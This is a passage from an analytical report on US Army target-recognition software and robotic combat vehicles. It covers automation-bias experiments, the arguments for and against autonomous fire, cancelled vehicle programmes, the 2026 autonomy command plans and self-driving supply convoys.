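Don Reago, who directed the Army laboratory behind the ATLAS software, said it would not determine whether anyone was hostile. It might report that a person appeared to be carrying a weapon, and the soldier would decide what that meant. A later Breaking Defense article, however, said ATLAS was designed to determine hostility too. The difference matters because a camera may be enough to recognise a rifle but not to tell whether the person carrying it is an enemy, an ally or a civilian.

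By then, the Army had changed "Automated" in the system's name to "Aided". Thompson (2020) claims in an Army video description, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, that crews could engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one. This matches the goal in the 2019 notice, but it is a claim about speed and doesn't cover how often the software was right.

### Approving several targets at once

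Jette wanted to go further and ordered an experimental "automated turret" that would use ATLAS, with live firing tentatively set for June 2020. In an interview with Breaking Defense, he described two forms of control. In the first, the software proposes a shot and a person approves or rejects it. In the second, the software proposes five targets, the person confirms them, and the gun "automatically engages the five targets" and no others. He also suggested that an officer watching drone video might clear a platoon of robots to fire on a group of targets.

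Jette called the second arrangement "on the loop", and Breaking Defense compared it to the directive's supervised autonomous weapons. Under the directive, however, the gun would be semi-autonomous if the person approved five particular vehicles, and autonomous if the person approved a group and let the software decide which vehicles belonged to it. Either way, the turret would need an automatic trigger, which ATLAS lacked.

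Russell thought that if a person authorised an attack on a whole group, the algorithm would be making the decisions to fire, and he expected fully autonomous tanks to follow soon. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, praised the turret as a way to learn how far such software could be trusted. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experiment would produce both the evidence Work wanted and the automatic trigger that worried Russell.

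The Army has since tried target recognition on more vehicles. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* reports a test on the Army's main tank. Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) reports that the manufacturer BAE Systems planned to show its software on two types of armoured vehicle at Army exercises, after the 4th Infantry Division had experimented with similar tools. The Army has also worked on software that uses a squad's small drones to find threats, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*.

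### Whether the person is a real check

A person who approves whatever the software proposes slows the decision without adding any protection. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it.

The usual military example of automation bias is the Patriot, an Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In two separate accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and the system that tells friends from enemies. The first error came from an automated aid, and the Army's practice of defaulting to automatic settings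 made it easier for that error to lead to a launch.

Horowitz and Kahn describe a complicated series of human and machine failures, so a more sceptical soldier might not have prevented either accident. Still, the trained crews running these batteries did not save the aircraft. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also use Army and Navy air defence as a case study, and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

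In an opposite example, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

#### The nine-country experiment

Accidents cannot show how common either error is, so Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds.

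In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the chance of changing was about 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those who knew most. The researchers take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences between the groups are fairly small, at most nine percentage points.

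The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The experiment therefore measures how readily people defer to a machine, not how many wrong shots this would cause. The 23 percent figure also includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, so the rate was almost certainly higher when the advice contradicted it.

#### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 future Army officers, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, complete the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They compared only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

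The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, against 9.0 percent for the public. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimate that its advice misled cadets about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had finished testing, but this made little difference to the public.

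Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets chose whether to take part, and they were already better at the task during practice, when they got 77 percent correct compared with 52 percent for the public. The public also took the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became common.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust the more common error. That figure looks inflated because the paper appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and about 45 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 rounds, close to the paper's total of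 1,592.

The same method of counting probably understates automation bias, because it includes people whose first answer was already wrong and who could not be misled by advice to give that same answer. Among people who began with the right answer, wrong advice must have had a larger effect than the figures of 8 and 18 percent suggest.

#### From the experiments to a gun turret

The adviser in both experiments was wrong about as often as it was right. An army would not field target recognition software that inaccurate, but more accurate software may make its users less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more such errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A gunner who has seen the software identify 200 vehicles correctly may not check the next one carefully.

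The experiments also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they overlook a target because the software did not mark it, a mistake that an ATLAS crew could also make. No one in the experiments faced an enemy or risked killing someone on their own side, and the cadets earned a few bonus points for taking part.

How much protection a gunner adds depends on how many of the software's mistakes the gunner catches. Suppose the software wrongly marks 5 of every 100 objects as enemy vehicles. A gunner who catches four of those five mistakes still lets one wrong shot through, and a gunner who catches only one lets four through. The gunner also needs information that the software lacks, because if both rely on the same blurred infrared picture, they may make the same mistake.

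The engineers designed ATLAS with this problem in mind. The crew can turn it off, add objects to its list or remove them. Before firing, the gunner is supposed to look through the gunsight, which gives the most detailed view. Scharre advised marking possible targets in yellow instead of red, and making clear to soldiers that they could be court-martialed for killing civilians or their own side. Russell wanted the crew to search for targets themselves "rather than waiting for the machine to do it".

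Some of these safeguards work only in a crewed vehicle. Soldiers in a tank can put their heads out of the hatches to look and listen, but the operator of an uncrewed vehicle has only what its sensors send. The Army also hoped AI would let one person do the work of both commander and gunner, so that one person could control several robots. Combining the two jobs would remove the second soldier who might notice the first one's mistake.

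### If a jammed robot cannot ask

The most important argument for letting a ground robot fire without approval is that an enemy will jam the link to its operator, and a robot that needs approval cannot fire while the link is down. The argument also depends on the assumptions that holding fire would be worse than the mistakes the robot might make, and that the software can choose targets well enough without help.

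The first premise is well supported, since Russia and Ukraine constantly jam each other's robots, though Ukraine's growing number of robot missions shows that jamming does not always succeed. The second is only partly true, because an operator can select a target before the link fails and the weapon can then finish the attack alone. Even the 2012 directive's clause on lost communications allowed this.

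Outlook India notes that resistance to jamming does not make a drone autonomous. A drone can navigate without radio or GPS and still attack only targets an operator chose. The Ukrainian interceptors described earlier work much like this, with software completing an attack that a person has ordered.

Choosing a target beforehand works best for fixed targets such as bunkers. A truck driving at 10 metres per second will be 600 metres away after a minute, and the robot may not be able to tell it from another truck. Civilians may also arrive at the target, or the enemy may surrender, so an approval given before the link failed needs a time limit.

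The robot can also hold its fire. This is a better option for an uncrewed vehicle than for a tank, because an enemy who destroys the vehicle kills no one aboard. But it is risky if nearby soldiers depend on the robot's gun, because the robot may not fire when the enemy attacks them.

A commander could allow a robot that has lost contact to fire at unexpected targets, but only in a small area, for a short time and at one kind of equipment. Within those limits the software still chooses the targets, so the weapon is autonomous under the directive. How safe this is depends on how well the commander knows the area. The limits would protect civilians much better in empty desert than in a town, where the robot might find a bus or an ambulance among the enemy's vehicles.

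### If one operator has too many vehicles

The Army wants one soldier to run several robots. If each robot needs approval for each shot, and several find targets at once, some must wait. Suppose each decision takes 15 seconds and four robots request approval at the same moment. The soldier approves the last shot after a minute, and by then the target may have moved or fired. Some argue that the robots must therefore be free to fire by themselves.

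The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on having one operator for all four guns. The Army could let one soldier supervise four robots while they drive and bring in others to approve shots when fighting starts. The exponential and ratio formulas for driving do not determine how many people a fight needs, because self-driving saves time on steering, not on looking at targets. Using more people would reduce the manpower savings that made the robots attractive, but self-driving would still save time on steering.

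A person could also approve targets as a group. Approving five targets in one decision reduces the time the robots spend waiting, and the weapon can remain semi-autonomous. But if the person spends 10 seconds on the list, each target gets only two seconds. The gun also takes time to fire on each target, and the crew of the fifth vehicle may have raised a white flag by the time the gun reaches it. Jette wanted the person to see "some representation of the actual target" and not just a dot on a screen. Even then, the time available for each target limits how carefully the person can judge it.

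The Army could also have robots wait their turn for the operator's attention. Waiting does little harm if they are scouting unseen, but much more if they are already under fire. In the Army demonstration described earlier, one soldier could manage only a single robot during an attack. This is better evidence that one person will be overloaded than that software can safely take over. When an operator is too busy to look at a robot's camera, the robot may well be in a confused fight where software would struggle to tell friends from enemies.

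### If a person is too slow

Army officials often point out that the first tank to see the enemy and fire usually wins. Jette said that the human brain processes images about 60 times a second and a fly's about 80, and promised that the automated turret would be "as fast as a fly". If a computer can find and aim at a target faster than a person, the argument goes, an army that waits for a soldier's approval will lose to one that does not.

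The goal of ATLAS was to make gunnery three times as fast with a soldier still approving each shot. If an engagement takes nine seconds by hand, ATLAS would cut it to three. Removing the soldier could save at most those three seconds, and the turret would still need some of that time to turn. Most of the gain in speed comes from automating the search and the aiming, which the directive already allows in a semi-autonomous weapon.

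Three seconds could still decide a duel between tanks. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Obama, suggested that if adversaries removed slow-thinking humans from control of their weapons, the United States might have to do the same. Russell answered that "you can justify anything by saying 'What if our enemy does it first?'", and that the fear does not excuse a government from seeking an agreement. The two positions are compatible, because a treaty could remove the need for faster weapons, but only if other countries signed and kept it.

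The argument from speed is much stronger for defence against incoming missiles. An anti-tank rocket fired from 300 metres away and flying at 300 metres per second arrives in one second, too soon for anyone to recognise it and approve a shot. The Army has therefore begun fitting Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles with active protection systems, which detect rockets and missiles and shoot them down automatically. It has also used C-RAM, a land-based version of the Navy's Phalanx gun, against incoming rockets.

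One could therefore allow autonomy for defence only. A rocket has nobody inside, and its speed and path set it apart from most other objects, whereas an enemy tank has a crew, may look like a friendly one, and usually allows more time for a decision. But defensive weapons can kill people too. The Patriot accidents happened in air defence, and the automatic mode of Aegis could shoot down a crewed aircraft. A safer rule would limit automatic fire to objects that are both fast and small, instead of treating everything near the robot as an attacker.

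### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Jette argued that soldiers under extreme stress "may make more mistakes than robots", if engineers set the robots up correctly. This is plausible because software does not get tired or frightened. Kahn and colleagues describe the Vincennes as a case in which following the machine would have saved 290 people.

One such case does not show whether people or machines make more mistakes overall, and the Patriot accidents suggest the opposite conclusion. The two experiments cannot answer the question either, because they did not use working target recognition. The researchers decided when the "AI" would be right, so the results show how people treat advice, not whether a machine can recognise an aircraft better than a person.

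A fair test would present soldiers and software with the same scenes, including civilians, friendly vehicles, decoys and bad weather, and count wrong shots as well as missed targets. It would also test soldiers using the software, because a gunner with good software might do better than either alone. That result would support aided target recognition, not autonomous fire. Robert Work wanted trials to find out how often such systems make errors before anyone decided which tasks to give them.

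An average error rate would also leave out how the errors are distributed. One exhausted gunner may fire at the wrong truck while the gunner in the next vehicle holds fire, but if 50 robots run the same software, an enemy who finds a pattern that fools one may be able to fool them all on the same day. The software would also have to do more than tell one model of tank from another. Russell suggested imagining it in a truck-stop car park, where vehicles and people move unpredictably and close together.

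### Who is responsible for a wrong shot

A soldier who deliberately fires at a civilian can be charged, but critics argue that nobody would be properly responsible if an autonomous gun fired at one. The commander may not have known whom the gun would target, the programmer may not have foreseen the situation, and a machine cannot stand trial.

Defenders of such weapons can answer that the commander who sent the robot remains responsible, much as a commander is for an artillery barrage. This argument is convincing if the commander ignored a known fault or used the robot outside its approved limits, but less so if everyone followed the rules and the software failed in a way that testing had not revealed. International law can hold commanders responsible for failing to stop their subordinates' crimes, but a software failure is not such a crime.

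Keeping a human approver does not fully solve this problem. In a hypothetical case from an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and a legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. The commander neither built the software nor can fully check it, but has to answer for the result. According to the article, Australia had not yet published the standard for judging such a decision.

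The scenario is fictional, and the best-known real case is disputed. In 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had relied heavily on an AI system called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza and had approved its recommendations very quickly. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the outcome to the error rates that commanders had accepted, which would place responsibility with the commanders rather than the operators.

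The Cove proposes that units record which model made a recommendation, how confident it was and what a person did to verify it. A second officer would have to approve strikes with a high risk to civilians. These steps would help investigators find out who knew what, and could be adapted to a remote-controlled gun when there is time for a second opinion. The article presents them as drafts for units to try and reports no trials. The automation-bias experiments also did not test Scharre's belief that the threat of a court-martial would make gunners more careful, because nobody in them faced punishment for a wrong answer.

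## The Army's armed vehicles: from a 2001 goal to the Robotic Combat Vehicle and after

The Army has been planning armed uncrewed vehicles since about 2000 but has not yet fielded a fleet of them. A soldier controlled the gun in its main designs, so the designs differed mostly in how much of the driving the software was meant to do.

### The goal Congress set for 2015

In section 220 of the defense act for fiscal 2001 (*Public Law 106–398*), Congress set the armed forces a goal of fielding "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". It set a similar goal for long-range strike aircraft, with a deadline of 2010.

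To count toward Congress's goal, a vehicle could be autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, but the armed forces had to be able to send it out, give it new tasks, recover it and use it again. That would have included a tank that a soldier steered by radio but not a missile, which can't be reused.

The goal also applied only to vehicles the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, a programme still in planning, because Congress defined "operational ground combat vehicles" that way. If the Army had bought 900 of these vehicles, 300 would have had to be uncrewed, however many older tanks it kept.

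Congress set no penalty for missing the goal, but it reserved $100 million of DARPA's money for joint programmes on uncrewed aircraft and ground combat vehicles. It also told the Secretary of Defense to report on how the Army would move from its existing plan for Future Combat Systems to one "capable of meeting the goal", which suggests that lawmakers did not think the existing plan would meet it.

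Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, acknowledged that the Army would fall well short of the target. She called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. By then the Pentagon had cancelled the programme that was supposed to supply the fleet Congress had defined, so that fleet did not exist.

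### The robots of Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the Army's plan to replace the Abrams tank and the Bradley fighting vehicle with 14 crewed and uncrewed systems linked by a shared communications network. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* reports that even the Army considered the programme high-risk. The technology was new, and units could fight as intended only if all the systems worked together.

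Three companies were developing ground robots for it, according to *Robots are fearless* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. iRobot had a $51.4 million contract for a small successor to the PackBot. BAE Systems was working on the Armed Robotic Vehicle, and Lockheed Martin was working on the MULE (Multifunction Utility/Logistics and Equipment), a vehicle of about 3.5 tons.

The MULE had one version for carrying supplies, one for clearing mines and one for fighting. The armed version was to carry two Javelin anti-tank missiles and a machine gun. Soldiers would operate its weapons over the network, with aided target recognition. General Dynamics was developing a navigation system to drive the vehicles across difficult ground, so software would do much of the driving while a soldier controlled the weapons. The Army has still not fielded an armed vehicle that works this way.

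The Army gave up these vehicles one after another. The programme started in 2003, and the Army decided to defer the heavy armed robot in 2007, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the programme's vehicles. He thought serious questions about their design remained unanswered, and he worried that the vehicles did not reflect the lessons of close combat and counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*.

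The Army kept the armed MULE longer than the unarmed versions. In a letter of January 11, 2010, quoted by Defense Daily reporter Malenic, the Army told Congress that the supply and mine-clearing versions "did not meet rapidly changing threats, nor meet the Army's future mission needs". It planned to reuse some of their technology in the armed version. If unease about armed robots had driven its decisions, the Army would more likely have kept the unarmed ones.

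Later in 2010 the Army replaced the armed MULE with a plan for a Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, meant to do many jobs, including countering roadside bombs. GAO reported that the Army put considerable effort into defining what this vehicle and its navigation system had to do, but cancelled both in 2011, after eight years of work on the navigation system.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle: from three sizes to one

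In January 2019 the Army drew up a plan for three sizes of Robotic Combat Vehicle. They were to scout ahead of crewed vehicles, guard their flanks and deter ambushes. The Congressional Research Service obtained the plan, and the table gives its main features.

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Up to 10 tons | 10 to 20 tons | 20 to 30 tons |
| Maximum length | 5.7 m | 5.8 m | 8.9 m |
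| Transport | One per helicopter | One per C-130 aircraft | Two per C-17 aircraft |
| Weapons | Self-defence weapons, anti-tank missiles or recoilless guns | Enough to defeat light and medium armour | Enough to defeat any known enemy armoured vehicle |
| Expected survival | Army accepts its loss | Better than the light version | As good as a crewed vehicle |

Soldiers in a crewed vehicle were to control all three versions. The Army hoped that better software would eventually let one soldier run several robots, or let the robots operate in "a more autonomous mode". That phrase does not make clear whether the software would only drive or would also choose targets. Letting it choose targets could have required senior review.

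In January 2020 the Army announced plans to order four light vehicles from QinetiQ North America and four medium ones from Textron. It used a flexible prototyping agreement because it had not yet decided whether a full programme was feasible. The soldier experiments of 2020 and 2022 were meant to help it decide.

The Army kept changing its requirements. In August 2023 it put off the medium vehicle to concentrate on the light one, which its acquisition chief called "a necessary first step before going to larger platforms". By March 2024 it had replaced the family of vehicles with a single one, with a common chassis and elements of the medium design. McQ, Textron Systems, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh Defense competed to build it. The Army expected to choose a winner around March 2025, get eight more prototypes, decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip a first unit in fiscal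 2028 (October 2027 to September 2028).

The driving software was not ready for that schedule. After an off-road test in June 2024, an Army official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". The Congressional Research Service quoted another official who called the technology "not that great" and said it needed "a lot of intervention where the soldier has to step in". The Service asked why the Army planned to settle on one vendor while such problems remained. The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned the Army's continued spending on its own software, the Robotic Technology Kernel.

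Companies also complained that the Army was buying the robot's vehicle, software, payloads and radios separately, and that they could not tell how it would choose the parts or who would put them together. The Army replied that buying a complete system from one company could tie it to the wrong design. Buying the parts separately does make it easier to replace bad software without replacing the vehicle, but it also leaves the Army responsible for making them work together, which is hard when one of the most important parts is unfinished. Even optimistic Army leaders conceded that soldiers could use the early robots only for limited missions, but they argued that the robots would improve only if soldiers used them.

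### The decision to stop

In early March 2025, industry sources told Breaking Defense that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition. At about the same time, Army leaders put the programme on a list of possible cuts, while the Pentagon was looking to move 8 percent of its budget to higher priorities. The Army never awarded the expected contract.

On May 1 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Randy George, the chief of staff, announced that they would cancel programmes that were outdated, late, overpriced or hard to maintain. Their letter did not name the Robotic Combat Vehicle, but the Army also indicated that its development would stop. According to press reports quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Army said it still needed robotic combat vehicles but did not want to choose a single vendor and "pay almost $3 million per copy". It wanted to reopen the competition to find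 better machines and software.

At that price, the Army would have struggled to treat the robot as expendable, as it had once planned to do with the light version. A platoon that lost four would have lost almost $12 million worth of robots, not counting any crewed vehicles.

Lawmakers still wanted the Army to finish the prototypes and put $92.5 million into a spending bill for that purpose. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the Army was moving to cheaper robotic combat vehicles rather than abandoning them altogether. The design that Textron had reportedly won with was still effectively cancelled.

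### A cheaper vehicle and the soldiers to run it

In August 2025 the Army sent companies a request for information about cheaper vehicles, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*. The Army called the new effort the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle. The Army uses such requests to learn what companies can offer, and they do not commit it to buying anything.

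IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* (2026) gives a price cap of $650,000 per vehicle, a little over a fifth of the price the Army had refused to pay. IDGA does not name a source for the figure, and it organises defence conferences, including one with the new vehicle on its programme. The cap may not cover weapons, radios and driving software, so the real saving could be smaller.

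A lower price would let commanders take more risks with each robot, but it would not reduce the number of soldiers needed to control it. For $12 million, the Army could buy four robots at $3 million each or 18 at $650,000 each. The 18 cheaper robots would need 54 soldiers at the Fort Carson ratio of three soldiers per robot, which includes the crews of the control vehicles.

| | At $3 million each | At $650,000 each |
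|---|---|---|
| Robots for $12 million | 4 | 18 |
| Soldiers at the Fort Carson ratio | 12 | 54 |
| Operators if each can run four robots | 1 | 5 |

The last row excludes the crews of the control vehicles and assumes the software works well enough for one operator to manage four robots, as Rasch hoped. That software is more valuable when vehicles are cheap, because without it the Army would run out of operators long before it ran out of money for robots.

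### Platoons of soldiers and machines

The Army has also been planning units that combine soldiers and robots, which it calls human-machine integrated formations. Judson (2023), in *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*, quoted the idea behind them: "We should never again trade blood for first contact." Scouts have often discovered an enemy position by coming under fire from it, and the Army would rather lose a robot than a soldier in that first encounter.

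The first such platoon was due in fiscal 2027, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. The Army planned armoured and infantry versions, both with ground robots and drones. The robots in these platoons do not need to decide whether to fire. If the enemy shoots at a robot as it drives over a ridge, the robot has made contact, and a soldier watching through its cameras can choose what to do next.

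Rasch's office planned to give soldiers two platoons' worth of upgraded robots between October and December 2026. In the autumn of 2025 the Army hired AeroVironment to supply software to plan missions and control the robots. But in December 2025 Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense that the Army had not decided whether to keep that contract or the others for mixed formations. The Army's acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, was to decide in 2026. Miller also confirmed that the Army had ended the Robotic Technology Kernel, and said the Army should be willing to stop even new projects that no longer made sense.

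As of early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that the Army had formed either platoon. This does not prove that the plan failed, because the quarter had a few weeks left and the Army does not publicise every exercise. However, the trial units the Army announced in October did not include either platoon.

The Army had at least begun training leaders for such units. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) described a three-week course for officers and senior sergeants that opened in February. They studied what ground robots and small drones can do, the effects of terrain and weather, how to manage radio frequencies, and ethics. They also planned a defence and an attack with robots attached to their units. The course director said graduates were likely to return to brigades, battalions or companies that had a robotic formation.

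The best recent evidence on mixed formations comes from an Army Research Laboratory simulation described in Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). For two weeks, 13 soldiers operated one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an advanced aircraft and a shared set of small launched drones, while other people played the enemy. The soldiers adapted quickly, and they rated their workload as stable even as the missions became more complex.

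The result is encouraging for a formation with that many people. But 13 soldiers for two ground robots is far from one soldier for four robots, even though the 13 also had an aircraft and drones to run. The study also could not show how often real vehicles would get stuck or lose their links. Another study by the same laboratory listed trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and mental load as problems that still needed research.

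Dave Rowland, a retired colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, argue that a brigade cannot use large numbers of robots if each needs a soldier's constant control. In an analysis for the Modern War Institute that Military Times summarises, they expect soldiers to move from operating single robots to supervising several, then coordinating mixed teams, and eventually commanding autonomous formations through "mission command". Under this Army approach, a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They want brigades to start training with many robots now, before the technology is perfect, so that failures appear at home bases.

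A person can still choose every target if mission command covers only the robots' driving. For example, a commander could tell six robots to watch a valley, let the software pick their positions and have soldiers approve any shots. If mission command also covered the weapons, the software would choose the targets, which would make the robots autonomous weapons under the directive.

### Cost, requirements, software or policy

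Changing requirements hurt the Future Combat Systems robots most visibly. Their designers had begun work before the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan changed what the Army wanted from its vehicles, and officials gave that change as a reason in both 2009 and 2010. Technical risk mattered too, since Gates also doubted the vehicles' design. There is less evidence that the navigation software was to blame, because the Army cancelled most of the vehicles first, and the software could have lost its purpose even if it worked well.

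Price was the reason the Army gave most plainly for stopping the Robotic Combat Vehicle competition, and it then asked for something cheaper. The timing supports this explanation. Officials knew by June 2024 that off-road driving software needed a great deal of human help, yet they continued the competition for another nine months. They stopped it when the Pentagon was looking for cuts and payment was about to come due.

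The software was still part of the problem. A robot that needs constant human help needs more operators and better radio links, which makes it less useful to a commander whatever its price. The Army might have accepted $3 million per vehicle if one soldier could run four of them at once. Repeated changes in size and design also delayed the program, though there is no public estimate of how much they added to the price.

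There is no public record of the directive stopping any of these programmes. It could not have stopped the Future Combat Systems robots, because the Pentagon issued it in 2012, the year after the last of them ended. The Robotic Combat Vehicle's gun would not have needed senior review, because a soldier would have chosen its targets. Officials' published explanations for ending the vehicle programme do not mention the directive.

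The Army's failure to field even remote-controlled armed vehicles is further evidence that the directive was not the main obstacle. If it had been, the Army should have had little trouble fielding robots controlled by soldiers, and should have run into difficulty only when it wanted the guns to choose their own targets.

Policy could still have influenced the Army without causing it to cancel a programme. Kahn reported that some Pentagon leaders saw senior review as a barrier, and an officer who expected a long argument might never have proposed an autonomous gun. The Army may also have asked for remote-controlled weapons partly because it wrongly believed that the rules required a person in the loop. That would have made its robots less useful by tying them to radio links and operators. But the rest of the evidence points to ordinary problems of buying weapons, which would have remained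 even if the Pentagon had scrapped the directive.

### Project Agincourt and the Army's new deadline

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is meant to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. He named it after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger, heavily armoured French army, though France went on to win the war (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

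Hegseth argued in a memo that cheap, precise weapons built in very large numbers now threaten expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The same reasoning counts against a $3 million uncrewed combat vehicle.

He wants a four-star headquarters with its own staff, budget and power to buy equipment. Congress gave U.S. Special Operations Command a similar arrangement in 1987. According to the National Law Review, the president can create the new command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but its commander would need Senate confirmation and its budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has made its own proposal for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with narrower powers to buy equipment.

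In a November 30 memo, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set a deadline of January 7, 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command. They want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could therefore open on time with weaker powers than Hegseth described.

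On October 1, the day after Hegseth's speech, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle issued a memo ordering the creation of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and of a single office to buy the Army's priority autonomous systems. He told officials to prioritize several kinds of system, including combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and autonomous "fires" (the Army's word for artillery, rockets and missiles), and to field them no later than fiscal 2028. He also ordered the Army to add drone and robotics specialists to every unit that could use them.

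On October 13 General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, decided to build the new command out of the Futures and Concepts Command. That organisation had been active only since February, according to Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command*. A three-star general will lead the new command, which will absorb several research and testing organisations. Earlier in the year, the Army had also set up an office to add autonomous technology to its weapons programmes. It was unclear from Telle's memo whether that office would move under the new buying office. Bringing the work together could prevent a repeat of the disputes over who was responsible for the Robotic Combat Vehicle's parts, but it could also delay projects while staff find out who they report to.

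The new command's first job is to test larger robotic units than the two platoons Rasch had planned. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports that III Corps will test an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company and I Corps will test an autonomous fires battery. LaNeve also spoke of formations built around autonomous tanks, the kind of weapon that Horowitz considers among the hardest to build and test.

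Fiscal 2028 is also when the Army had expected to equip its first unit with the Robotic Combat Vehicle. That programme had begun in 2019 and already had four competing teams. Its successor was only at the request-for-information stage in August 2025, so a full fleet by September 2028 looks unlikely. A small number of adapted commercial vehicles is more plausible.

An autonomous rocket launcher has a somewhat clearer schedule. In December 2025 Miller expected three or four companies to show prototypes around July 2026, after which the Army might sign 18-month agreements to develop them. If it signed them in October 2026, the work would finish in April 2028, five months before the deadline at the end of the fiscal year. A six-month delay would miss that deadline.

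The plans call these systems "autonomous", but a person might still decide when they fire. A launcher could drive itself to a firing position and then launch rockets at coordinates a soldier had chosen, and a robotic tank could wait for its operator to select a target. In a recent Army trial at Fort Bragg, a turret for shooting down drones needed human authorisation to fire, according to Military Times. Public accounts of Telle's memo list the kinds of system he wants without specifying who would select their targets. If the Army wants any of them to choose and attack their own targets, it will have to complete both stages of senior review before the end of September 2028, unless they qualify for an exemption or a waiver.

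## The Army's unarmed vehicles: self-driving trucks, supply carriers and breaching machines

The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so they need no senior review, however autonomous they are. The Army can therefore buy a driverless truck under the same rules as any other truck. It has worked on autonomous vehicles since 1999 but has not yet equipped its truck companies with driverless trucks. This slow progress is further evidence that engineering and purchasing have held back the Army's robots more than the directive has.

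### How a convoy follows its leader

The Army's simplest self-driving truck follows the path of the truck in front. A driver and a truck commander ride in the lead vehicle, which marks its path with electronic points. Major Benjamin Hormann, the project officer, compared the points to the pellets in Pac-Man, according to Military Times' *Robot truck convoys?* (2021). Each follower picks up the points and drives to them in order, while a kit electronically controls its accelerator, brakes and steering.

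The lead crew does the hardest part of off-road driving, which is choosing the route and judging the ground. Each follower has to locate itself on the trail, keep its distance and detect anything that has moved into the way since the leader passed. If the trucks drive at 10 metres per second, 50 metres apart, the first follower reaches each point five seconds after the leader, but the ninth reaches it after 45 seconds, long enough for a person to walk onto the track. The followers also do not respond to stop signs and cannot turn left across traffic by themselves, so the Army kept them off civilian roads.

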